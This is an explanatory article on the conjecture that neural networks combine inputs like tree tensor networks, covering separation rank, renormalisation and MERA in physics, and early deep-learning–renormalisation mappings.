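# Neural networks as tree tensor networks: what the correlation-structure claim says about how deep models store and combine information

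## What the claim says and the terms it uses

A tree tensor network is a large table of numbers written as many small tables joined in the shape of a tree. Physicists use tree tensor networks to describe systems of many interacting particles, and numerical mathematicians use them to represent functions of many variables. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have also applied them to neural networks, the trainable programs behind image classifiers and language models. That work led to the general claim that the correlations in a neural network's computation have the structure of a tree tensor network.

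The claim concerns how a network combines the parts of its input. If the claim holds, a network processing a sentence condenses neighbouring words into summaries, then condenses neighbouring summaries into summaries of longer stretches, until a single summary covers the sentence. The words in a phrase affect the result only through that phrase's summary, which can hold a limited amount of information. Physicists call this kind of repeated summarising coarse-graining, and it is the main step in renormalisation, their procedure for finding which details matter at each scale.

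The question matters in practice for interpretability, the study of how a trained network's internal workings produce its outputs. Researchers would know where to divide a network with this structure into parts, and could study what passes between them. The claim is a theorem for convolutional arithmetic circuits, a family of image networks. It is an open conjecture for transformers, the design behind current language models, and some ways of wording it are false or have no content. Distinguishing these cases requires a few definitions.

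### Tensors, contraction and trees

A tensor is a table of numbers with several indices. Its order is the number of indices, and the dimension of an index is the number of values it can take. A 4-by-3 matrix is a tensor of order 2, with dimensions 4 and 3. A tensor with N indices of dimension d has d^N entries, so it quickly becomes impossible to store as N grows. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,257. A table of its outputs for every full-length input would need 50,257^1,024 rows, a number with more than 4,800 digits.

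Contraction joins two tensors by summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication is the familiar case: C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj, where summing over k leaves only i and j. A tensor network is a large tensor written as small tensors contracted in this way. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, draws each small tensor as a shape with one leg per index and each contraction as a line joining two legs. The bond dimension of a link is the number of values its shared index can take, and it limits how much information can pass from one side of the link to the other.

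In a tree tensor network the lines form no loops, so exactly one path connects any two inputs (*A gentle introduction to tensor networks*, 2025). The trees discussed here have inputs only at the leaves, the outermost tips. *Lecture Notes of Tensor Network Contractions* (2017) describes the layers of such a tree as successive steps of coarse-graining, in which each tensor in the lowest layer groups two particles into one, each tensor in the next layer groups two of those groups, and so on to the top.

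### An example with eight inputs

A function f of eight inputs, x1 to x8, each equal to 0 or 1, has a full table of 2^8 = 256 entries. In a binary tree with bond dimension 2, four tensors at the bottom each join a pair of neighbouring inputs to one upward link, and two tensors in the middle each join two of those links to another upward link. Each of these six tensors has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 entries. A 2-by-2 matrix at the top joins the two halves. The tree therefore uses 6 × 8 + 4 = 52 numbers instead of 256. With 32 inputs, the same design uses 244 numbers, while the full table has about 4.3 billion.

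However, 52 numbers cannot reproduce every table with 256 entries. Separation rank describes this restriction precisely. For a split of the inputs into two groups, A and B, the separation rank of f is the smallest number of products of the form g(A)h(B) that add up to f. Physicists call the same quantity the Schmidt rank. A function with separation rank 1 is separable, meaning that it is the product of one factor that depends only on A and another that depends only on B.

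For a function with finitely many input values, the separation rank is the rank of a matrix containing the function's table of values, with one row for each setting of A and one column for each setting of B. Rearranging the table this way is called matricisation. Splitting eight two-valued inputs into halves gives a 16-by-16 matrix, so a general table can have rank 16 across that split, while the tree with bond dimension 2 allows a rank of at most 2.

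That limit is a case of the minimal-cut bound. The proof starts with any set of links whose removal leaves no path between A and B. If each of these links is fixed at one value, the rest of the network splits into pieces, none of which contains inputs from both groups, so the result is a product g(A)h(B). Summing over all values of the cut links gives f, and the number of terms is the product of those links' bond dimensions. The separation rank therefore cannot exceed that product. The tightest bound comes from the minimal cut, the separating set with the smallest product. The link joining an input to the tree can also be cut, and has dimension 2 in this example.

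| Split of the eight inputs | Minimal cut in the tree | Bound on the rank | Largest rank of a general table |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} and {3,4,5,6,7,8} | one link above a pair | 2 | 4 |
| {1,2,3,4} and {5,6,7,8} | one link at the top | 2 | 16 |
| {1,2,5,6} and {3,4,7,8} | two links above pairs | 4 | 16 |
| {1,3,5,7} and {2,4,6,8} | four input links | 16 | 16 |

The tree can reach rank 16 in the last row. An example is the function f that equals 1 when x1 = x2, x3 = x4, x5 = x6 and x7 = x8, and 0 otherwise. With the odd inputs as rows and the even inputs as columns, its table is the 16-by-16 identity matrix, which has rank 16. The tree can still represent f easily, because each bottom tensor only compares the two inputs in its own pair, and f has rank 1 across the two halves.

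*Deep Learning and Quantum Entanglement* (Levine, Yakira and colleagues, 2017) applied the minimal-cut bound from physics to convolutional arithmetic circuits. The bound holds for any tensor network, with or without loops. A converse holds for trees, where removing any one link splits the inputs into two groups. If a table has rank at most D across every such split, some network on that tree with bond dimension at most D reproduces the table exactly. Saying that a function fits a given tree therefore means that its ranks across these splits are low, which researchers can in principle check without knowing how the function came about.

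### Why the choice of tree matters

If f instead equals 1 when x1 = x5, x2 = x6, x3 = x7 and x4 = x8, the rank across the two halves is 16, and no choice of the 52 numbers reproduces the function. A different tree, which pairs x1 with x5, x2 with x6 and so on at the bottom, can reproduce it.

The same thing happens with the function (a1 + a2)(b1 + b2). Across {a1, a2} and {b1, b2} it is a single product, so its separation rank is 1. To split it across {a1, b1} and {a2, b2} instead, multiply out the brackets:

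a1b1 · 1 + a1 · b2 + b1 · a2 + 1 · a2b2

The four factors in a1 and b1 are linearly independent, and so are the four in a2 and b2. The sum therefore cannot be written with fewer terms, and its separation rank is 4.

A claim that a network "has tree structure" is therefore vague unless it specifies the tree. The choice of tree also matters when physicists approximate quantum states. *Tree tensor network states represent low-energy states faithfully* (2025) explains that small bond dimensions suffice when the shape of the network matches the pattern of dependence in the state. One can also fit the tree to data, as the method in *Tensor tree learns hidden relational structures in data to construct generative models* (2024) does. On price movements of S&P 500 shares, it found a structure that corresponded to the index's eleven sectors.

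### What rank does and does not measure

Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, formally define the correlation that a function induces between two regions of its input as its separation rank. A low rank means that a short summary of each region is enough to compute the output, though the regions may still interact strongly. For example, the parity of eight binary inputs is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, so flipping any input changes the output. Its separation rank is still only 2 across every split of the inputs into two groups, because the output depends only on whether each group contains an odd or even number of 1s.

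A tiny change to a table can also change its exact rank. The 2-by-2 table with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01) has rank 2, although it barely differs from a table of rank 1. The usual remedy is the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of products ordered by weight. The weights are called singular values, and in this example they are about 2.005 and 0.005. Keeping only the products with the k largest weights gives the best approximation of rank k, as Taylor recounts. A trained network's table will almost never have an exactly low rank, so any realistic version of the claim is that a few singular values account for nearly all the weight across each link of the tree.

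Trees are convenient for this purpose because cutting any link divides the tree into two disconnected parts, so the singular values across that division belong to that link. Cutting a link in a loop leaves the network connected, so the decomposition applies less directly to networks with loops.

### From neural networks to tables

A neural network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of trained weights and then applies a nonlinear function, such as the rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are called the layer's activations. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image or a sequence. Convolutional networks often follow convolution with pooling, which merges a window of neighbouring values into one.

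A transformer instead keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. In GPT-2 this list has 768 numbers. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back to it. Attention layers carry information between tokens, using the current activations to compute how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. The other layers act on each token separately.

None of this is a tensor network as it stands, because contraction only multiplies and adds. Taylor points out that the notation, having come from quantum physics, cannot express nonlinear functions or even the copying of a value. For example, to square a number x, a tensor network needs x at two separate leaves. Copying inputs this way weakens the limits that a tree would otherwise impose, because one input can then reach the result along several paths.

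Tabulating a network's outputs avoids this difficulty. Suppose a network with rectifiers has eight two-valued inputs. Running it on all 256 input settings and recording the value of one output each time gives a tensor of order 8. This tensor has a definite rank across every split of the inputs, whatever nonlinear function the layers apply. The same holds for language models and image classifiers, because text has a finite vocabulary and digital images have finitely many brightness levels, although their tables would be too large to write out.

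This gives the claim a meaning for every network, but the claim can easily become empty, because any table is a tree tensor network if the links are wide enough. For eight two-valued inputs, dimension 4 above each pair and 16 at the top is enough. Collura, Dell'Anna and colleagues, who compared neural networks with tensor networks as descriptions of quantum states, note that the translation often requires an exponentially large bond dimension. *Tensor Network Computations That Capture Strict Variationality, Volume Law* avoids this large bond dimension by relaxing what counts as a tensor network. It maps general feed-forward networks, in which information runs only from input to output, onto efficient "tensor network functions". Being some kind of tensor network is therefore not distinctive, and the claim has content only if it specifies a tree over the inputs, a bond dimension far below the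 worst case, and an acceptable error.

### Four meanings of "correlation structure"

So far "correlation" has meant dependence between inputs in the function that a network computes, and the theorem about arithmetic circuits holds for this sense. Researchers also use the term for the data, the activations and the weights, and evidence about one of these does not necessarily apply to another.

In data, correlation is statistical. Mutual information measures it as the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. *Tensor network language model* (2017) uses the term in this sense when it compares chains and trees of tensors as models of text. Inputs can be correlated in this sense without a function depending on them jointly, and the reverse is also possible. For example, a function f that is 1 when two independent coin tosses differ and 0 when they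 match has separation rank 2, even though the tosses have no mutual information. If two varying inputs are always equal, they do have mutual information, but a function that returns the first and ignores the second is still separable.

The two meanings are connected for models that assign probabilities. A language model gives a probability to every possible text, and those probabilities form a table. If a tree tensor network with bond dimension D reproduces that table, the mutual information across any one link is at most log2 D bits. Two halves of a text that share 20 bits of mutual information would therefore need a link of dimension at least 2^20, or about a million. So measurements of mutual information in text can tell us about the function the model computes, if the model has learned the statistics of text well.

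Activations are correlated when they vary together as the input changes. These correlations depend on how a network carries out its function as well as on the function itself. For example, duplicating a hidden unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies gives the network two perfectly correlated activations without changing the function it computes. A related problem arises with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as combinations of a few items from a large learned dictionary. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) explains that a standard sparse autoencoder only adds its items together, so it cannot distinguish a compound concept from the joint occurrence of its parts. A variant called PolySAE therefore adds products of two and three items, using roughly 3% more parameters on the small version of GPT-2.

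The remaining sense concerns the weight matrices. *Tensorization is a powerful but underexplored tool for compression and interpretability* (2025) describes reshaping a weight matrix into a higher-order tensor and approximating that tensor with a small tensor network. A good approximation shows that the weights contain redundancy, but the tensor's indices label positions within a matrix and have no fixed connection with words or pixels. The order of a layer's hidden units is also arbitrary. Shuffling them, along with the matching weights in the next layer, leaves the function unchanged but can change the ranks of the reshaped matrix. TQCompressor, a compression method that Tarasov and colleagues review, permutes rows and columns to get a better compression ratio. Tarasov and colleagues also warn against reading hidden causes into the factors of such a network. A chain of tensors can describe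 a hidden Markov model, in which a sequence of unseen states generates the data, but only if its entries are non-negative and suitably normalised. The factors of a weight matrix rarely meet those conditions. Of the four kinds of evidence, a compressible weight matrix is the weakest support for a claim about how a network combines its inputs.

### Who has made the claim

Nobody appears to have stated the general claim for trained transformers, either in a paper or on the forums where interpretability researchers post, and there is no proof of it. It is best regarded as a conjecture that combines ideas from several lines of work.

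Cohen and Shashua, and Levine and colleagues, proved the mathematical part of the claim for convolutional arithmetic circuits. They also tested whether more conventional convolutional networks behaved similarly, but they did not extend the theorems to transformers.

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, come closest to a general statement. They study deep multilinear models, which replace the usual nonlinear functions with multiplication. A simple building block is the bilinear layer, whose outputs are sums of products of pairs of its inputs. They show that the single large tensor describing such a model decomposes on a tree, with identical tensors throughout each layer. Every leaf of this tree receives a copy of the whole input, and the number of copies doubles with each bilinear layer, from two for one layer to 4,096 for twelve. The branches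 therefore separate copies of the input rather than parts of it, so a narrow link puts no direct limit on how the first half of a sentence interacts with the second. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues name the reliance on multilinear models as their main limitation, since it excludes most leading architectures.

*On Neural Networks as Infinite Tree-Structured Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2024) gives a broader result by constructing an exact match between neural networks and tree-shaped diagrams of random variables. Those trees are infinite, but the conjecture requires a finite tree with narrow links.

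The idea of scale comes from researchers who want to apply renormalisation to interpretability. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) proposes to find the natural scales for coarse-graining a network's features, and to establish when finer detail can safely be ignored. A forum agenda, *renormalization roadmap*, starts from evidence that networks learn features at varying levels of granularity. Both proposals fit well with a tree tensor network, but neither requires one, because summaries at the same scale may overlap or exchange information with each other. The dependencies then form loops, which a tree cannot have.

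In an August 2026 survey, Tarasov and colleagues describe interpretability as one of the least developed uses of tensor methods in language models. Besides Taylor's notation, they list three substantive contributions: the analysis of bilinear layers, PolySAE, and TensorLens, which rewrites an entire transformer as one order-4 tensor that changes with the input. As the survey describes them, none of the three proposes a tree over the input words or measures ranks across one.

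## Coarse-graining and tree networks in physics, 1966 to 2008

Tree tensor networks grew out of attempts to describe matter near a critical point, where the difference between two phases, such as water and steam, disappears. Wilson's Nobel lecture, *The Renormalization Group and Critical Phenomena* (1982), describes drops and bubbles of every size mixed together there, from atomic dimensions up to visible ones. In ordinary water, atomic fluctuations average out over larger distances, and the equations of hydrodynamics describe what remains. Near the critical point the fluctuations do not average out, so a theory has to account for every scale, and coarse-graining began as a way to do this one scale at a time.

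Kadanoff (1966), in *Scaling Laws for Ising Models Near Tc*, introduced the idea for the Ising model of a magnet, a lattice of spins, each +1 or −1, in which neighbouring spins tend to agree. Kadanoff divided the lattice into cells much larger than one site but much smaller than the distance over which spins stay correlated. He assumed that the spins in a cell mostly line up, so a single +1 or −1 can represent the cell, and that only neighbouring cells interact directly. The cells then form a new Ising model with its own effective temperature and magnetic field.

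Both models describe the same magnet, so their predictions must agree. Kadanoff used this requirement to derive relations among the exponents that describe a magnet near its critical point, such as the exponent for how quickly the magnetisation vanishes as the temperature rises. The relations held exactly in two dimensions, where Lars Onsager had solved the model in 1944. In three dimensions they agreed with numerical estimates to within about two and a half standard deviations. Kadanoff's two assumptions remained unproved. Wilson's *Renormalization group and critical phenomena* (1971) recast the block picture as differential equations. His general method also let the interactions take a more complicated form after each step, whereas Kadanoff had fixed their form in advance.

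### Renormalisation on a line of spins

For spins on a line, every step of the procedure can be solved exactly, as MIT's lecture notes *Position Space Renormalization Group* show. Each pair of neighbours a and b contributes a factor e^(Kab) to the probability of a configuration, where K is the strength of the interaction. Because ab is always +1 or −1, this factor is proportional to 1 + t·ab, where t = tanh K. This t is also the correlation between neighbours, meaning the average value of ab. It is 0 when the spins are independent and approaches 1 as neighbours become almost certain to agree.

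The procedure groups the spins in pairs and summarises each pair with one value. The obvious rule is a majority vote, which needs a tie-break because the two spins can differ. If the first spin breaks ties, the summary always equals the first spin, so the rule keeps every other spin.

The next task is to find how the remaining spins interact. Each discarded spin s sat between two kept spins, a and b. Adding up the probabilities for s = +1 and s = −1 gives

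Σ_s (1 + t·as)(1 + t·sb) = 2(1 + t²·ab)

because the terms containing a single s cancel. This has the same form as before, with t² in place of t. After rescaling, which means measuring distance in units of the new spacing, the result is another line of spins with half as many members and a weaker interaction. The procedure can then start again. If neighbours begin with a correlation of 0.9, five rounds take it to 0.81, 0.66, 0.43, 0.19 and 0.03.

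A fixed point is a setting that a round leaves unchanged. Here t = t² has two solutions, t = 0 for independent spins and t = 1 for complete agreement. A small departure from a fixed point is relevant if it grows from round to round and irrelevant if it shrinks. If t starts 0.01 below 1, the gap grows to about 0.02 and then 0.04, so this departure is relevant. If t starts 0.01 above 0, one round reduces the gap to 0.0001, so a departure of the same size is irrelevant at t = 0. Whether a detail matters therefore depends partly on the fixed point. Any line with t below 1 ends up at t = 0, so it looks disordered from far enough away.

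Nelson and Fisher extended the exact treatment to lines in which second neighbours also interact and to a "ladder" of spins. They also confirmed that rounds of different sizes combine consistently. In two and three dimensions, magnets can have another fixed point, at their critical temperature. Wilson used it to explain why liquids, magnets and alloys have the same critical exponents even though their atoms differ. He argued that repeated coarse-graining removes the atomic details that distinguish them. Exact solutions are rare in these cases. Efrati, Wang and colleagues explain in *Real Space Renormalization in Statistical Mechanics* (2013) that most systems require an approximate transformation, ideally one that can be improved with more work. Tensors allow this because their bond dimension sets how much each summary retains.

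### From grouping steps to a tree

The state of N quantum spins is a table of numbers with one index per spin, and the squared sizes of its entries are probabilities. Two groups of spins are entangled if the table has a Schmidt rank above 1 across the split between them. Vidal (2009), in *Entanglement Renormalization*, describes how to coarse-grain such a table with a small tensor called an isometry. For a block of two spins, the isometry has one index for each spin and a third for the block's summary. Two spins with two values each have four joint settings, and the isometry keeps χ combinations of them, where χ is the bond dimension of the link leading upward. Kadanoff's single +1 or −1 per block corresponds to χ = 2.

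Steven White found the best choice of combinations in 1992, as part of his density matrix renormalization group, a method for computing the lowest-energy states of quantum chains. He kept the combinations with the largest singular values across the split between a block and everything outside it. If all the discarded singular values are zero, the coarse-grained table gives exactly the same predictions as the original.

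Each row of isometries halves the number of indices, and the stacked rows form a binary tree tensor network. Shi, Duan and Vidal (2006) showed in *Classical simulation of quantum many-body systems with a tree tensor network* that an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate a quantum system with this structure if the entanglement across every edge of the tree stays bounded.

### How correlations decay

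A chain and a tree differ in how quickly distant positions become independent. Suppose each spin on a line equals its left-hand neighbour multiplied by a random sign, and the signs are independent with average value c. Neighbours then have correlation c. Two spins r places apart differ by a factor equal to the product of r signs. Because the signs are independent, this product has average c^r, so the correlation decays exponentially with distance. This is the earlier line of magnets with t = c, where t is squared in each round because the distance between neighbours doubles.

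The spins can also form a binary tree. The top spin is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and every other spin equals its parent multiplied by an independent random sign with average c. Only the leaves are visible. Their joint probabilities form a tree tensor network with bond dimension 2, because each link carries one hidden spin. If the closest common ancestor of two leaves is h levels up, the path between them has 2h links, so their correlation is c^(2h).

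An ancestor h levels up has 2^h leaves beneath it, so leaves that first meet there are typically about r = 2^h places apart. Substituting h = log2 r gives

c^(2h) = c^(2 log2 r) = r^(−2 log2(1/c))

This is a power law with exponent 2 log2(1/c). When c² = 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the correlation falls as 1/r. On a very large tree, the correlations averaged over all pairs of leaves at each of the distances 1, 2, 4 and 8 are 1/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/24. Correlation decays far faster along a chain with the same c. At a distance of 64, it is about 2 in 10 billion on the chain, while two leaves that meet six levels up the tree have a correlation of 1/64.

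Silvi (2011), in *Tensor Networks*, finds the same contrast between chains and trees for quantum states. Power laws are typical of critical points, where no single length sets the range of the correlations. Slow decay in data may therefore be a sign of hierarchy, and researchers have since looked for such decay in text.

### The problem at the boundaries

The correlation c^(2h) depends on where two leaves meet in the tree, which their distance apart determines only on average. With eight leaves and c² = 0.5, the correlation between neighbouring leaves takes three different values.

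| Neighbouring leaves | Levels up to the common ancestor | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, 3 and 4, 5 and 6, 7 and 8 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 and 3, 6 and 7 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 0.125 |

Leaves 4 and 5 are as close together as leaves 3 and 4 but only a quarter as correlated, because the tree splits between them. The correlation between leaves 4 and 5 is 0.125, the same as between leaves 1 and 8 at opposite ends. The effect worsens as the tree grows, and with 1,024 leaves the correlation between the middle two is about 0.001. In a uniform magnet, every pair of neighbours is equally correlated, so these differences come entirely from the choice of network.

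Wider links reduce the problem but have a drawback, which Hallam, Grant and colleagues describe in *Compact Neural Networks Based on the Multiscale Entanglement Renormalization Ansatz* (2017), a paper on compressing layers of an image classifier with tensor networks. With wider links, the tensors high in a tree have to deal with neighbouring inputs as well as distant ones, which limits their ability to describe the long-range correlations that a hierarchy is supposed to capture.

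Vidal traces the problem to the grouping step. An isometry can absorb the entanglement between two neighbours in the same block, so it need not appear at the next level. But if a block boundary separates them, each block's summary has to preserve its half of the pair. These short-range details accumulate from level to level, although renormalisation is supposed to remove them. As a result, two materials in the same phase that differ only in their small-scale details can end up at different fixed points.

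The bond dimension must grow to hold these details. Vidal first posted his original paper on the remedy, *Entanglement renormalization*, in 2005. It gives the entanglement entropy between a block of L spins and the rest as about (1/6) log2 L bits for a quantum version of the Ising line at its critical point. This entropy measures, on a logarithmic scale, how many singular values carry appreciable weight. Doubling the block adds about a sixth of a bit, which is manageable for chains of a few thousand spins. In two dimensions, the entropy of a square block typically grows in proportion to its side, so the required bond dimension grows exponentially with the side, and only small systems are feasible.

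### Disentanglers and MERA

Vidal's remedy was to apply a small tensor, called a disentangler, to the two sites on either side of each boundary between groups before each grouping. The disentangler transforms the sites reversibly, so it loses no information, and is chosen to remove as much of their short-range entanglement as possible. The isometries then group the sites as usual. On eight leaves, disentanglers first link 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 6 with 7. After the first grouping, another disentangler links the summary of leaves 3 and 4 with that of leaves 5 and 6.

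Suppose that, in a classical system, leaves 4 and 5 always have the same sign. Replacing leaf 5 with the product of the two is reversible, because multiplying the product by leaf 4 recovers leaf 5. The product is always +1, so the right-hand branch no longer has to carry a copy of leaf 4's value. A quantum disentangler can do the same for an entangled pair, turning a table of rank 2 into one of rank 1.

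The layers of disentanglers and isometries form the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz, or MERA (an ansatz is an assumed form for a solution). Vidal tested the procedure on the critical Ising line, with blocks of up to 16,384 spins. With disentanglers, a bond dimension of 8 kept the truncation error at each step below 5 in 10 million, and the dimension stayed constant from one level to the next, as it should at a fixed point. He estimated that without disentanglers, the largest blocks would need a dimension of roughly 500 to 1,000 for the same accuracy.

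Vidal's *A class of quantum many-body states that can be efficiently simulated* (2008) explains why a constant dimension is enough. In a one-dimensional MERA, isolating a block of L neighbouring sites means cutting a bounded number of links at each level. Each level can therefore contribute a bounded amount of entropy, and because the number of levels grows as log L, the total entropy can too. In a tree, a block that fills one branch has only one link to the rest, so its entropy cannot exceed log2 χ bits, where χ is the link's dimension, however large the block is.

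MERA also produces power laws, for much the same reason as a tree does. Two sites r places apart are connected by a path whose length grows as log r, and at a critical point each level reduces their correlation by a constant factor. In Vidal's 2009 calculation for the critical Ising line, a MERA of dimension 16 gave an exponent of 0.124997, compared with the exact value of 0.125. The corresponding correlation between spins falls as r^(−0.25). A power law in data is therefore consistent with a hierarchy but does not prove that the hierarchy is a tree.

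Disentanglers introduce loops into the network. The two outputs of the disentangler between leaves 4 and 5 enter different branches, which meet again higher up and close a loop, so a single link no longer has its own rank as it does in a tree. Disentanglers are also larger tensors. With a bond dimension of 8 throughout, a disentangler has 4,096 entries, while an isometry that joins two links has 512. In the version that groups three sites at a time, the number of operations in each optimisation step grows as χ^7, so doubling the bond dimension χ multiplies it by about 128.

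Some calculations can still be done exactly. The value of a quantity at one site of a one-dimensional MERA depends on at most four links at any level, a region physicists call its causal cone, so the work needed to compute it grows only as the logarithm of the system's size. *Scaling of contraction costs for entanglement renormalization algorithms including tensor Trotterization* (2024) describes this as an advantage over general grid-shaped networks, which require approximations even for local quantities.

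### Matching the network to the system

Physicists choose among these shapes according to the correlations they expect. A chain suits a one-dimensional system away from its critical point, because the entropy of a block stops growing once the block is larger than the range of the correlations, so a moderate bond dimension is enough for a chain of any length. At the critical point, MERA is more suitable. Cirac and Verstraete (2009), in *Renormalization and tensor product states in spin chains and lattices*, emphasise that such schemes map several spins to a smaller number of spins, whereas a tree maps them to one. In higher dimensions, keeping more than one spin makes it possible to reproduce an area law, in which a block's entropy grows with its boundary.

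By the same reasoning, the drop between leaves 4 and 5 is a defect only when the system has no boundary there. If the eight leaves were words and a clause ended after the fourth, the weaker dependence across that point could be accurate.

Physicists also still use trees for systems that are not hierarchical, because a network without loops can be contracted exactly in polynomial time. *Tree tensor networks for many-body localization in two dimensions* (2025) uses them to simulate how disordered two-dimensional materials change over time. Its method adjusts the tree's layout to the material, grouping nearby sites first.

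## Deep learning compared with renormalisation, 2013 to 2019

The comparison between deep learning and renormalisation starts from the idea that depth in a network corresponds to scale. Each round of renormalisation replaces many variables with a few summaries, and later rounds use only those summaries. In a layered network, each layer similarly works only from the previous layer's output. If the early layers of an image classifier turn pixels into edges, the later layers can combine those edges into shapes, but they cannot recover any detail that the edges leave out.

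Applying a function to data can never increase the mutual information between the data and something else, so a sequence of layers can lose information but never add it. The comparison with renormalisation also requires the layers to lose short-distance detail first and keep what matters over long distances. Between 2013 and 2019, physicists tried to show that they do, using learning algorithms, equations and experiments on simulated magnets.

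### MERA as a learning algorithm

Bény (2013), in *Deep learning and the renormalization group*, turned MERA, Vidal's layered network with disentanglers, into a method for learning ordinary probability distributions. Bény generated data by running MERA from the top down, the reverse of Vidal's bottom-up coarse-graining. It starts with a few variables on a coarse grid, and each layer applies random rules to produce a finer grid with more variables. The finest grid holds the data, such as the pixels of an image.

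Bény placed two restrictions on each layer. A coarse site may influence only the block of finer sites it represents and sites near that block. A layer also must not create correlations between distant sites if its input has none. Each layer can therefore add correlations only at its own scale. As in MERA, these restrictions make it possible to calculate the exact probabilities for any small group of sites with little computation.

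Training adjusts the rules so that small neighbourhoods in the model match those in the data. This is enough if local correlations determine the whole distribution, which physicists often assume because the energy of many physical systems is a sum of terms that each involve a few neighbouring sites. It fails for other data, such as eight bits that are random except that the last always equals the first. Any seven bits in a row look like independent coin tosses, so a method that compares only short stretches would never detect that the first and last bits match.

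Bény expected images to violate the assumption too, and proposed training one scale at a time. The algorithm would fit the finest layer to short-range correlations, use that layer in reverse to coarse-grain the training images, and then fit the next layer to the result. The reverse step may require random sampling, which the simpler version avoids. Bény did not test either version on data. The review *Machine Learning for Quantum Matter* (2020) describes a later approach that built renormalisation into a reversible, hierarchical generative network. Its developers used it to find mutually independent collective variables in the Ising model and to speed up simulations.

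### Boltzmann machines and variational renormalisation

Bény designed a learning algorithm to resemble renormalisation. Mehta and Schwab (2014), in *An exact mapping between the Variational Renormalization Group and Deep Learning*, made a bolder claim about an existing one, the restricted Boltzmann machine. This is a network with a layer of visible units v, which hold the data, and a layer of hidden units h. All units are binary, and connections run only between the layers. Each joint setting has an energy

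E(v,h) = Σ_j b_j h_j + Σ_ij v_i w_ij h_j + Σ_i c_i v_i

and a probability proportional to e^(−E(v,h)). Summing over h gives the machine's distribution over data. Training adjusts b, w and c to bring this distribution close to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two are identical. To build a deep network, researchers train one machine, treat its hidden values as data for a second machine, and so on.

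Kadanoff's variational form of renormalisation, from the 1970s, also uses hidden spins. Let H(v) be the energy of the original spins, so that their probability is proportional to e^(−H(v)). A function T(v,h) with adjustable parameters couples them to a smaller set of spins h, whose energy H′ follows from summing over the original spins:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(T(v,h) − H(v))

The method sets the parameters so that the free energy, −log Σ_v e^(−H(v)), changes as little as possible.

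Mehta and Schwab connected the two procedures by setting T(v,h) = H(v) − E(v,h). The terms in H(v) then cancel:

e^(−H′(h)) = Σ_v e^(−E(v,h))

The right-hand side is the Boltzmann machine's probability of h, up to a normalising constant. The coarse-grained spins therefore have the same energy as the machine's hidden layer.

This identity is exact, but it follows directly from the definition of T. Mehta and Schwab note that it holds for any Boltzmann machine, whatever the form of its energy. It therefore holds for untrained machines as well as trained ones, and even for machines with more hidden units than visible ones, which do not compress anything. So the identity cannot show that training makes a network discard short-range detail.

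Mehta and Schwab also call a renormalisation step exact if it meets a condition they later named the trace condition, Σ_h e^(T(v,h)) = 1 for every v. Under their mapping, this sum equals e^(H(v)) Σ_h e^(−E(v,h)), so the condition means that the machine reproduces the data's distribution exactly. Kadanoff's procedure and training usually only approximate this, the first by minimising the difference in free energy and the second by minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

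In one of their two examples, Mehta and Schwab designed a deep network by hand for a line of spins. Each layer keeps every other spin, so the couplings follow the earlier rule that replaces t with t². They point out that half the visible spins are not connected to the hidden layer, so the network contains no information about them.

In their other example, they simulated a 40-by-40 Ising magnet slightly above its critical temperature and trained a stack of Boltzmann machines on tens of thousands of samples. The layers had 1,600, 400, 100 and 25 units. Each hidden unit came to depend on a local patch of spins, and the patches were larger in higher layers. The network could roughly reconstruct the large-scale pattern of a sample from the 25 top units.

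The network's design did not specify which spins were neighbours, so the patches reflect something it learned from the data. However, Mehta and Schwab had penalised the weights, choosing a penalty strong enough to prevent every unit from connecting to every other. A unit with few connections can reproduce its input well by connecting to spins that usually agree, which in a magnet are neighbours. Local patches are therefore weak evidence of renormalisation. A stronger test would check whether the hidden units keep the right information about each patch, or whether the temperature changes from layer to layer as the theory predicts.

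### Hierarchical data and the argument over the mapping

In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) explain the value of depth by the way data are generated. They describe a multi-stage process, y0 → y1 → … → yn, in which each stage depends only on the one before. In one of their examples, about ten cosmological parameters determine the statistics of density fluctuations in the early universe. The fluctuations determine the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, which mixes with radio noise from our galaxy before a satellite records the result as about 10^12 numbers. The learner's task is to work back from yn to y0.

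Their theorem concerns sufficient statistics, which are summaries of yn that keep everything it reveals about an earlier stage. Let T_i be the most compressed summary that is sufficient for y_i. Because y_i affects the data only through y_(i+1),

P(y_i | yn) = Σ P(y_i | y_(i+1)) P(y_(i+1) | yn)

where the sum runs over the values of y_(i+1). The last factor depends on the data only through T_(i+1), so T_i can be calculated from T_(i+1) without going back to the data. A deep network can therefore reverse the process one stage at a time without losing anything relevant.

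Lin and colleagues also proved that a network with fewer layers can need far more units. With a generic smooth nonlinear function, a network needs 2^n units to multiply n numbers in a single hidden layer, but only about 4n if it multiplies them in pairs along a binary tree. For 32 numbers, that is about 4.3 billion units against 128. But if every number is 0 or 1, one steep sigmoid unit is enough, because the product is 1 only when the sum is n.

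This argument supports depth but has little bearing on trees over the input. The stages form a chain, and each stage is a complete description of the system, such as a whole sky map. A step to the next stage may freely mix distant parts of that description. For example, the cosmological parameters affect every part of the sky.

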